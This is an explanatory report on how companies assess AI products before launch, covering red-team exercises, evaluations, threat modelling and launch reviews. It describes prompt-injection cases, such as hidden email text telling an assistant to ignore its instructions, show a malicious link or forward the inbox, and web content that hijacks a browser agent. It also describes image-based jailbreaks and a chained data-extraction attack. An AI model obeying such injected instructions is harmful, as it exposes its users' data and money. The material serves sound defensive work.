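# AI safety assessment before product launch: how red-team findings lead to fixes and to changes in safety frameworks

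## What safety assessment before launch involves and who does it

In a safety assessment before launch, a company tries to find out how an AI product could cause harm and to reduce the risk to a level that someone in the company will accept. The assessment covers security faults, such as a chatbot that lets an attacker read a user's files, and broader safety problems, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to a person who asked in good faith. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that a single team, which attacks Google's products to see what harmful content they will produce, ran more than 350 exercises in 2025.

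### Models and products

A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces text or images. A product is what people use. It combines one or more models with other components, such as standing instructions, filters, connections to email and files, an interface, and rules about who may have an account. Assessors have to look at both, because the same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another.

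The harm that a model's weakness can cause depends on the product the model is built into. For example, models sometimes fail to tell their user's instructions apart from instructions in the text they are processing. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a web page, email or file, which is called prompt injection. In a plain chat window, where the user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, a hidden command can spoil the summary but do little else. The same model can do more harm in an assistant that reads the user's inbox. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's experience of testing more than 100 products, uses such an assistant to illustrate a scheme for describing threats. A scammer sends an email containing hidden text, and when the user asks for a summary, the assistant displays a malicious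 link. If the assistant can also send mail, the hidden text could instruct it to forward the inbox to the scammer. The assistant carries more risk than the chat window because strangers can send it text, it has access to private data, and it can act.

Developers can also fix a problem without changing the model. An assistant that asks its user before sending any message is much safer, even if the model is still as easy to trick. Testing a model on its own can also make a product seem less safe than it is. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, the model produced some harmful images in response to hostile prompts. The team then turned on filters for prompts and images and tested it again, because the public would use it with those filters.

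*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), from the Berkman Klein Center, summarises an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare trying to make a model nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but rejects the conclusion that safety is never a property of the model. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. The reply is more convincing, because a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot send its own server-side filters along, so any protection that remains has to be in the model.

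The case for testing the whole system has grown stronger for products that act on a user's behalf. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) points out that deployment brings new threats and new defences, such as detecting and banning malicious users, that tests of the model alone cannot take into account. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It warns that model-level evaluation alone will miss some failures. For instance, an attacker can plant information early in a long session that skews later steps without making any single step look wrong, so testers can find the problem only by running the whole task.

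### The loop

Companies describe the work as a cycle and differ mainly in their labels. Microsoft uses four headings (govern, map, measure, manage) from a framework by NIST, the US standards institute, and adds release and post-release stages. Google lists research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch review and monitoring. Both companies identify risks, test, fix, retest, decide whether to launch, monitor and revise the rules. Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and schedules meetings for office workers, illustrates these steps.

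Because Cowork can act for its user, it had to go through a "Sensitive Use" review, an extra check that Microsoft reserves for high-impact uses. The reviewers and the company's red team first identified the risks as prompt injection, harmful content, inaccurate work, and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across many requests.

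Testers use two methods, red teaming and evaluation. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers, or as troubled or careless users, to find faults. Google calls it "unstructured, adversarial testing" and uses it to look for risks that standard tests might miss. The red team records each fault as a finding, with the steps that reproduce it, the weakness behind it and the harm it could cause. An evaluation is a repeatable test, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, that measures a behaviour the testers already know about. (Some writers use "evaluation" for both methods.) *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, explains that red teamers can change their attacks as they go, but their exercises are hard to compare with one another. A benchmark allows comparison because it gives every model the same prompts, but its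 prompt list is harder to update.

Assessors need both red teaming and repeatable tests. A red teamer who gets an assistant to leak one email has shown that a leak is possible, but not how often it happens. If the team turns that attack into a few hundred variants with a scoring rule, it can measure the leak rate before and after a fix. Microsoft's RAMPART tool turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to IT Brief Australia.

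A mitigation is any change that makes a harm less likely or less severe, whether in the model, the surrounding software, the product design or the rules of access. The mitigations Microsoft describes for Cowork are mostly in the product's design. Cowork must get explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. It can access only the data that its user can already access, and it flags suspected injections. Mitigations also have drawbacks, the most common of which is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When the MAI-Image-1 team tightened its filter to reduce risky depictions of children, the filter also blocked some innocent pictures, and the team judged the reduction in risk worth the extra blocking.

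Testers retest after a fix because it may block the reported attack but not similar ones, or may break something that used to work. For Cowork, Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" across the risks it tested but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell how much risk remained.

The next step is the launch review, in which the company uses the evidence collected to decide formally whether to release a model or product. Some faults are launch-blocking, so the company must resolve them first. The risk left after mitigations is called residual risk, and someone has to accept it for the launch to go ahead. The company bases its decision partly on its safety framework, its written rules on which risks it tracks, what level of risk triggers which safeguards, and who decides. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A system with "High" capability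 could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A system with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. Developers often publish a system card with the release, describing the tests, results and safeguards. A company can also approve a release in stages. Cowork, for example, went to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June.

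After launch, the company watches for incidents, which are events in which a product already in use causes harm or nearly does. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft used lessons from those cases to tune its filters. It also uses faults found in earlier agents to plan tests for new ones. Its first list of agent failures, from April 2025, was based largely on interviews and forecasts. In June 2026, after a year of real tests, it added seven categories and urged red teams to treat them as mandatory.

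### Where the practice came from

Hiring people to attack one's own product is an idea from software security. Microsoft says it has done red teaming for more than two decades, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams*. AI red teaming also grew out of adversarial machine learning, which studies how doctored inputs can cause a model to make wrong predictions. The founder of Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, recalls the field's researchers in an SC Media commentary as the "neglected middle child of computer science". In 2020, Microsoft says, it worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on a catalogue of security failures in AI systems, which has since grown into a reference work named ATLAS.

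Generative models widened red teaming beyond security, because a system that writes fluent text can do harm even when nobody has broken into anything, for example by encouraging a user who talks of self-harm. Testers now play distressed teenagers as well as hackers. Microsoft describes its red team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and harms of this kind. Agents widened the scope again, to include what a system does with someone's files, accounts and money. Microsoft's team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, which the company says is 1.5 times the previous year's total.

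### Who takes part

The product team designs, builds and ships the product, and is usually responsible for fixing problems. It may work for a different company from the one that trained the model. Ofcom found that firms that build applications on generative AI, such as Snap with its My AI chatbot, often do their own red teaming even when the model's developer has already done so, because they know their users and the harms most likely on their platforms. Ofcom considers this most important when the developer withholds some of its own results.

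The red team attacks the product, and policy staff write the rules that determine what counts as a fault. At Anthropic, for example, the Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy, which defines how people may use the company's Claude models, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*. Without such rules, a red teamer who gets a chatbot to discuss drug doses cannot tell whether the response is a fault.

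Outside testers bring some independence and knowledge that a company lacks, especially about weapons and national security. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from firms including Apollo Research. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and the evaluation group METR. Outside testers' independence is limited because they generally work with the access a developer grants them. Ofcom noted that some researchers and civil society groups cannot carry out independent assessments.

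The final step is approving the launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, a launch review forum approves model releases.

### Who finds faults and who repairs them

At Microsoft, the red team finds faults and the product team fixes them. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the company's red-team operations, compared the red team to a car's dashboard indicator light, measurement and evaluations to the "full workup", and the mechanic to the product team and the security engineers who build defences for many products at once. Ofcom describes another arrangement, in which the red team also works on the fixes, for instance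 by adding filters. Small firms probably have to do it this way.

There are several reasons to have a red team find flaws and the product team fix them. People are poor at imagining how something they built could fail, and they have reasons to hope it won't. But the product team knows the code and has to live with the side effects of a repair. Skilled attackers are also scarce, and they would cover less if they had to write the patches too. Microsoft's red team ran just over 100 operations in 2025, while the company logged nearly 2,500 reviews in a twelve-month period that partly overlaps. The two figures count different things, but they suggest that the specialists attack only a small share of what ships and that product teams must test the rest themselves.

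The process is weakest when the red team hands its findings to the product team. Ofcom stresses that red teaming does not itself mitigate risks, and experts told the regulator that firms find it hard to add safeguards afterwards and sometimes skip the step "in their eagerness to deploy". The team that receives the findings also has to meet the release date. It may block only the exact prompt in a finding, which is why Westerhoff wants product teams to fix the underlying patterns too. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work side by side. Both keep the red team involved after it delivers its findings.

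People also disagree about how closely those who assess extreme risks should work with those who build the models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across existing teams. Calcalist quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Assessors inside a development group learn of new capabilities earlier, when the design is easier to change, but they may also report to a manager whose main concern is the launch. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and a spokesperson told the news site TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety (TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model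 risks* (2026)). If so, the assessors still answer to someone whose job is safety, which resolves much of the concern about who manages them.

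## Finding risks while the product is being designed

Before a product exists to attack, assessors work from descriptions of what the team wants to build, who will use it, what data it will access and what it will be able to do. The company uses an intake record to decide how closely to review the project. An impact assessment lists who the product could affect and how. A threat model describes how an attacker or an accident could cause harm. Companies sometimes combine these documents, and they revise them as the product develops.

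### Intake

Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes the review procedure at Microsoft Digital, the company's internal IT organisation, which had more than 80 AI projects under way at the time. During the design phase, engineers register each system in a mandatory online tool. They enter a title, a description and their division, and name the "champion", a colleague with expertise in responsible AI who will review the project. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements.

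Teams across Microsoft now answer a small set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Factual questions are sensible because an engineer can more easily slant an answer about whether a product is risky than one about whether it can send email. A project goes to Sensitive Use review if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Reviewers received more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 30% of them involved agents or systems with similar autonomy.

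In a report to the OECD, Google (2025) described a catalogue of risks that it uses to work out which ones matter for a given launch. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a governance body, reviews the first ethics and safety assessments of new model capabilities, so that developers get its advice while they are still building. Microsoft has published its assessment form, which makes its procedure easier to examine.

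### The impact assessment

The second version of Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard requires a team to write an impact assessment early, typically when defining the product's vision and requirements. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts.

Microsoft's (2022) template opens with a description of the system, its planned release dates, and the places and languages it will serve. The team then lists the intended uses, specifying who will use the system, for what task and where. For each use, the team explains whether the system would solve the problem and names the people affected, with the benefits and harms to each. It also picks one of five descriptions of the human role, which range from people stepping in only when the system raises an alert to nothing happening until a person approves. For an agent, that choice is a large part of the design, and the team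 has to make it before anyone writes code.

The team next lists known limitations, uses it does not support, predictable failures, and misuse, "whether intentional or unintentional". After a section on data, it lists all the harms in one table with its first ideas for mitigating them. One completed copy that is public is Callaghan Innovation's *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, which the New Zealand agency wrote for a chatbot pilot called GovGPT. Under languages, the agency listed fluent spoken te reo Māori as something a future version might support. A reviewer can already tell from that entry that some New Zealanders would get a poorer service at launch.

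At minimum, the PM (the manager running the project) verifies that the assessment is complete. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed, and the team obtains any other approvals its organisation requires. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so the form its teams use today may differ. The new version combines core requirements with extra ones for particular cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

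### Threat modelling

An impact assessment for an email assistant might record that a stranger could obtain the user's private messages. A threat model describes how that could happen. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* defines threat modelling as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks early. It explains that the established methods assume software with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing. Generative models don't fit those assumptions well, because they can answer the same request differently each time and text written by a stranger can redirect them.

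Microsoft's guidance for AI systems has engineers begin with what they need to protect, including less obvious assets such as users' trust and the correctness of answers. They trace how the real system behaves from end to end, consider how someone might deliberately misuse it, and design the architecture to limit the damage. For agents, Microsoft has added methods for finding threats such as misuse of tools, an agent gaining permissions it should not have, false information planted in its memory, and interference between agents. More than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on these methods, so the company evidently expects product engineers to do much of this work themselves. Product and assessment teams then check that the risks have been identified and dealt with. (Biosecurity specialists do a related exercise when they map the steps at which a model could help someone make a weapon.)

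Microsoft's red team describes threats with a fixed set of terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out these terms and illustrate them with the email assistant from the previous section. They do not name a tactic for that example, but in another case they classify prompt injection as "defense evasion", meaning getting past safeguards.

| Part of the scheme | What it records | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
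| System | The model or complete application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate, hostile or not | A scammer who can email the user |
| Tactic | A broad stage of the attack | Getting past the assistant's safeguards |
| Technique | The method for that stage | Prompt injection through hidden text |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the attack | Send an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a link, then request a summary |
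| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware |

Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because each suggests a different fix. Nobody knows how to make a language model distinguish instructions from data every time. But the harm in this example also depends on the assistant displaying a link that the user can click. If the product team removes links from summaries, the scammer can still fool the model but gains much less. An attack can also exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need several mitigations.

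The scheme also covers failures in which nobody intends harm. For example, if an assistant summarizes a message for a busy employee and leaves out a payment deadline, the actor is the employee, the weakness is the unreliable summary, and the impact is a missed payment. The product team has no attack technique to record but still needs to fix the fault.

### Starting from the harm

Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that the red team start there, by deciding what harm would matter and then working backwards through the ways someone could cause it. They argue that testers who start from attack strategies are less likely to produce findings tied to real risks. For example, a tester with a favourite jailbreak might spend a week getting the email assistant to write rude poems, which would do very little harm.

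Suppose instead that the team starts from "an outsider reads the user's private email". The outsider could use the malicious link or the assistant's ability to send mail, if it has one. A third route doesn't require tricking the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted responses from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the pieces of text as they were sent. The model didn't cause this leak, and only a more secure way of transmitting the text could fix it. A team that started from prompt injection would probably have missed it.

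Working backwards can still produce more routes than the team has time to test, so the team narrows the list by looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. Larger models can often read instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. It is also likely to have only rudimentary knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may also make it more susceptible to jailbreaks.

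The setting also narrows the list of risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using a model for creative writing with using it to summarise patient records. Invented details are welcome in a short story but dangerous in a medical history, so the team building the medical product should spend more of its time on accuracy.

### What a team can change early

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information in that text. Training and filters make a leak less likely but cannot rule it out. When these defenses fail, the product's design determines how much an attacker gains.

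For the email assistant, the team could leave out the ability to send mail, so that hidden text can't make it forward the inbox. It could let the assistant read only the messages the user selects, so that a successful attack exposes only those. Or it could require the user to confirm each outgoing message, which gives the user a chance to notice a strange recipient. Each of these restrictions makes the assistant less convenient, but they are easier to adopt early in the design, before other features depend on full access to the inbox and marketing has promised it. After that, a team is more likely to add another filter instead. OpenAI restricted what its ChatGPT agent could do at launch for similar reasons.

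During design, assessors can also question whether a feature should exist. Microsoft (2022) decided to scrutinise every system that claims to infer people's emotions, and its Standard calls for an upfront assessment of whether such a system is valid. Later testing for misuse cannot fix a product that is unable to tell from a face whether someone is angry. Microsoft also limited its office agent, Copilot Cowork, which refuses requests to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.

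Google limits data access less strictly in Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's own data. Google says users choose whether to connect each new source and can hold conversations without personalisation. These choices protect people who decline, but someone who connects everything still depends on the other safeguards.

### Google's design for agents in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser agent shows how a threat model can shape an entire product. The agent clicks and types on websites for its user, who is often already logged in. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to every browser with such an agent. In this kind of attack, instructions hidden on a malicious site, in an advertisement or in a customer review could make the agent spend money or give away private data.

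The model that plans the agent's actions has to read web pages, so attackers can always reach it. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that steers it to follow the user's instructions over the page's. Google designed the rest of the system on the assumption that these defenses will sometimes fail.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, guards against attackers hijacking the agent's goal. It checks each proposed action against what the user asked for and can veto it. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the planner proposes a bank transfer, the critic should refuse. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the unfiltered web page, so hidden text on the page cannot reach it directly. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. The critic's isolation also gives it less context.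 If a fake review steers the agent to a dishonest T-shirt seller, the critic might well allow the purchase, because the user asked for a T-shirt.

Limiting which sites the agent can use addresses a different threat, which is that a hijacked agent could carry data from one site to another. Browsers normally keep sites apart, so a shopping page cannot read your email in the next tab, but an agent that works across sites could undo that separation. For each task, Google's design lists the sites the agent may read and the sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that is never exposed to untrusted web content decides which sites belong on each list. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an attacker could otherwise have the model put private data into an address and then visit it. Parker acknowledges that Google first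 built a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

Google adds a classifier that scans every page for prompt injection while the planner works and blocks actions based on content it flags. Parker concedes that it cannot catch everything, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Human confirmation guards against the model's mistakes as well as attacks. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It asks again before signing in with a saved password, which the model can never read directly. Before making a payment or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or have the user finish the job. It can only try because recognising a consequential action on an unfamiliar page depends partly on a model's judgement, whereas a fixed list works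 the same way every time. Confirmation also depends on the user reading the request, and people who see many requests may stop reading them.

Google tests the combined defenses with automated attacks and uses the attacks' success rate to judge engineering changes. Parker gives no figures, so outsiders can see that the defenses address different threats but cannot tell how often an attack gets through all of them. Google has also offered up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries.

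### How early assessment goes wrong

Teams often start assessing risks late. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) cites earlier research which found that developers struggle to start impact assessments and need guidance throughout. Microsoft Digital's procedure could allow such delays, because the registration form is fairly short and engineers provide detailed documentation of data, harms and mitigations at the release assessment, when the solution is nearly ready to go live. A team that first thinks seriously about harm at that point may discover that its product reads too much data when everything has already been built around that data. The older rule, which required approval before development, guards against this better. Champions can also help if they join during design and read more than the form.

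Teams can also fill in the form as a formality. At minimum, Microsoft's template requires the PM to confirm that the document is complete, but a complete document can still be wrong, and the PM usually wants the project to go ahead. With automatic routing, one careless answer can send a risky project to the lighter review. Microsoft says it has added quality control for this. Its guide for completing the assessment tells teams to "pause and explore" and marks the sections they should write together, including the list of people affected. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form, warns that an assessment cannot certify that a system is completely safe or fair. It is meant to help teams add items to their backlog, the list of work to do. Using the backlog is probably the better remedy, because a harm is harder to forget when an engineer is assigned to address it by a due date.

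A subtler mistake is to think only about attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent and overlooks accidental failures. They think it is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers harmful content than when an attacker extracts the same content. This seems right, because the ordinary user, unlike the attacker, wasn't looking for the content and had no reason to be on guard.

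Teams can find risks during design by considering how ordinary users will behave. The team behind Copilot Health, Microsoft's assistant for health questions, worried that people would leave out important details. For instance, someone might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. A factually correct answer about muscle strain could then be dangerous. The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions, a change that a search for jailbreaks would not have suggested. Past products can also show what users are likely to ask. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) report in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that earlier releases led Google DeepMind to expect questions about medicine, employment and current affairs, so the company paid particular attention to those answers.

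### The cost of assessing a design that keeps changing

Early risk assessments can become outdated because designs change. A team can spend weeks analysing a feature that it drops a month later, or approve an assistant that only reads email and then let it send messages. Weidinger and colleagues connect this difficulty to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best after they have developed and deployed it, when they have less power to shape it. They recommend evaluating at several points, since teams can change more of the design after an early check, while later checks can measure effects more accurately.

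Parker writes that Google could not easily get this trade-off right for Chrome's site limits without seeing how the limits interfered with users' tasks, so it shipped the simpler version and planned to tune it. Google could tune the limits later only because it had already built a component to enforce them.

Naval Tripathi, who co-leads responsible AI work at Microsoft Digital, said on the company's blog that these reviews may seem to slow teams down but ultimately speed them up. Microsoft also credits the reviews with helping teams avoid delayed releases and rollbacks. This is plausible, but the company is describing its own process and gives no figures. The case for early work is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which data the product can read, whose text reaches the model, and what the product can do without approval. A filter's exact threshold can be set later,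 once there is something to test.

Teams also need to reopen the assessment when those decisions change, and an annual review is too slow for a product that gains a new tool every month. Microsoft requires an update when there is a new intended use. A new model should also require one, even if the use stays the same. For example, a team that skipped base64 attacks because its small model could not read them needs to run them when it switches to a larger model.

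## Running the red-team exercise and recording what it finds

Once a working version exists, the red team can try the attacks predicted in the threat model and look for others. The organisers must first decide what to attack, who will attack it and when. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) advises pairing each area of testing with questions or hypotheses: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a homework chatbot, one hypothesis might be that a 14-year-old who asks about dieting will get advice that encourages an eating disorder. A tester with this hypothesis knows whom to imitate and what counts as a fault.

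### Testing the model or the whole product

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both standalone models and complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will miss faults. For example, one video-processing application used an outdated copy of the video program FFmpeg, so an attacker could upload a doctored video file and use it to reach internal systems.

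Another operation combined several weaknesses. The testers used prompts in a language scarce in training data to discover the application's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the application write a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data.

Testing the model alone can still show a developer where the model's safety training falls short. Microsoft's testers examined a model that accepts text and images. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of instructions on an image. That result matters to every product that uses the model and accepts images, and a test of one text-only product would have missed it. A firm that builds on someone else's model, though, should probably spend most of its testing effort on its own application.

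### Access and timing

Testers' results also depend on which version they can use. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safety measures | What the model can do before refusals hide it | It is harder to use and unlike what will ship |
| Model with some safety measures | Whether refusals hold, while training continues | It lacks the product's other protections |
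| Model and product safeguards together, before launch | Whether the safeguards stop attacks | Monitoring and enforcement may be missing |
| Released product | How well users are protected in practice | Users have already had access |

Findings from an early version can be out of date by launch if the model has gained abilities or safeguards since. Some exercises run long enough to cover several versions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises with public reports, and two of those reports mentioned testing for six or seven months before release. A product team that ships every few weeks does not have that long, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red teaming in industry competes for time and attention within release cycles.

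Organisers can work backwards from the launch date and leave enough time to repair and retest the slowest fault they can reasonably expect.

### Choosing the testers

Staff can start testing early because the company doesn't have to worry about showing them unreleased technology. They also know where earlier versions failed. OpenAI sometimes has staff test first so they can tell outside testers where to look.

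Outside scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models handled biology protocols and laboratory safety. Outside testers of its DALL-E image generators found that "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. But outside testing is expensive, and it can spread knowledge of a working attack. It also lets some researchers and businesses see technology before their competitors do.

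Feffer, Sinha and colleagues add that an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release because it has conflicts of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to enforce it. A mixed team helps only if someone has to respond to its recommendations. The researchers also found weaknesses in exercises that used crowdworkers. The workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to topics on which the model failed easily, leaving harder ones untested.

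Automation can help a red team run more tests. Microsoft's red team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks over several messages and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so human experts have to judge those.

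Google also relies on people for most of its exploratory work. Its content red team, which completed the 350-plus exercises in 2025, tests text, audio, images, video and agents. The team also uses automated attacks to search more systematically. For agents, Google built a sandbox that imitates websites and known attacks, so that a misbehaving agent cannot harm anyone on the real internet.

Human and automated red-teaming work well in sequence, because people are better at noticing new kinds of fault, which programs can then explore more thoroughly. Human testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used these prompts as an automated evaluation.

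Human testers also need support, since they may spend weeks reading or watching disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

### How instructions shape what testers find

Before testing starts, the organisers write instructions that explain the product, the risks to look for and how to record results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how much these instructions affect the results. It reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions did little more than ask testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

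The team then ran an experiment with language models as the attackers. It took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. The rewrites named each harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making the poison ricin.

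An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and an automated method refined them against each of five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each answer out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in moderate detail | 16.1% |
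| Harm named specifically | 17.3% |
| Short instructions | 18.0% |
| Medium-length instructions | 14.9% |
| Long instructions | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Some differences were larger than these averages show. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly, but only 5.1% when they named loss of life. Naming a dangerous topic apparently triggered refusals that vaguer prompts did not. Across the five models, psychological-harm attacks succeeded most often, 22.7% of the time, when the instructions were most specific. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

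Few findings in an area are only weak evidence that the product is safe there, because the number of findings can depend on the instructions the red team was given. A team might record 5 successes in 100 attacks on GLM-5.2 with one set of instructions and 14 with another. Organisers should try several versions of the instructions before concluding that an area is safe, and they should publish or at least describe those instructions with the results.

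The experiment involved no human testers, so some of its results may not apply to them. For example, a definition of harm might make an attacking model more cautious but help a person. The researchers also didn't vary length, examples and definitions independently, so other features of the five original texts could explain the differences in results. The main patterns appeared again when the team used a stronger model as the attacker and then as the target. The general conclusion is therefore better supported than any specific rule, such as always including examples.

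### What to write down

Engineers can do little with a screenshot of one bad answer. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the type of risk, its level, and how they decided on that level. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes an automated testing platform, adds the attack method and a score for how fully the target complied. Neither list includes who should make the fix. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues propose planning questions that cover who is in charge of the mitigation and how the company will judge whether it works.

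Here is how a team might record a fault in a wellbeing chatbot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | Model version, settings and the full conversation: a bereaved user hints at self-harm in the second message and asks for help sleeping in the sixth |
| Rate | 3 harmful answers in 50 tries |
| Suspected weakness | The model gives too little weight to earlier messages |
| Harm | The user receives sleep tips and no offer of help, and may come to serious harm |
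| Severity | High |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a date for the repair |

Microsoft's red team has tested chatbots in conversations with imaginary users, including some who had lost a loved one or intended to harm themselves. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give testers examples of acceptable and risky responses. In such cases, testers often have to guess at the underlying weakness because they have little insight into why a model answered as it did. An engineer who treats the guess as a fact may fix the wrong thing.

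Testers may also disagree about whether they have found a fault. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts. Some didn't know how to classify an answer that begins with a refusal but then provides the harmful content. Others asked whether bomb-making instructions count as harmful if they wouldn't work. If the record includes the complete answer and the rule the tester applied, someone else can review the decision.

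Testers sometimes find behaviour that no existing rule covers. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. This could help with fraud, and it was also not how the product should behave. Ahmad and colleagues write that in such cases the company has to decide whether to create a policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

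### Estimating how often a fault occurs

Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, testers need to repeat each prompt. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, one of its prompts asked for a picture of a secretary talking to a boss. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders of the people in the images by hand.

In the wellbeing example, 3 harmful answers in 50 tries is a rate of 6%, but with so few tries the true rate could be quite different. If the tries are independent, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 17%. If the true rate were about 1%, a tester would see 3 or more harmful answers in 50 tries only 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 17%, seeing 3 or fewer would be equally rare.

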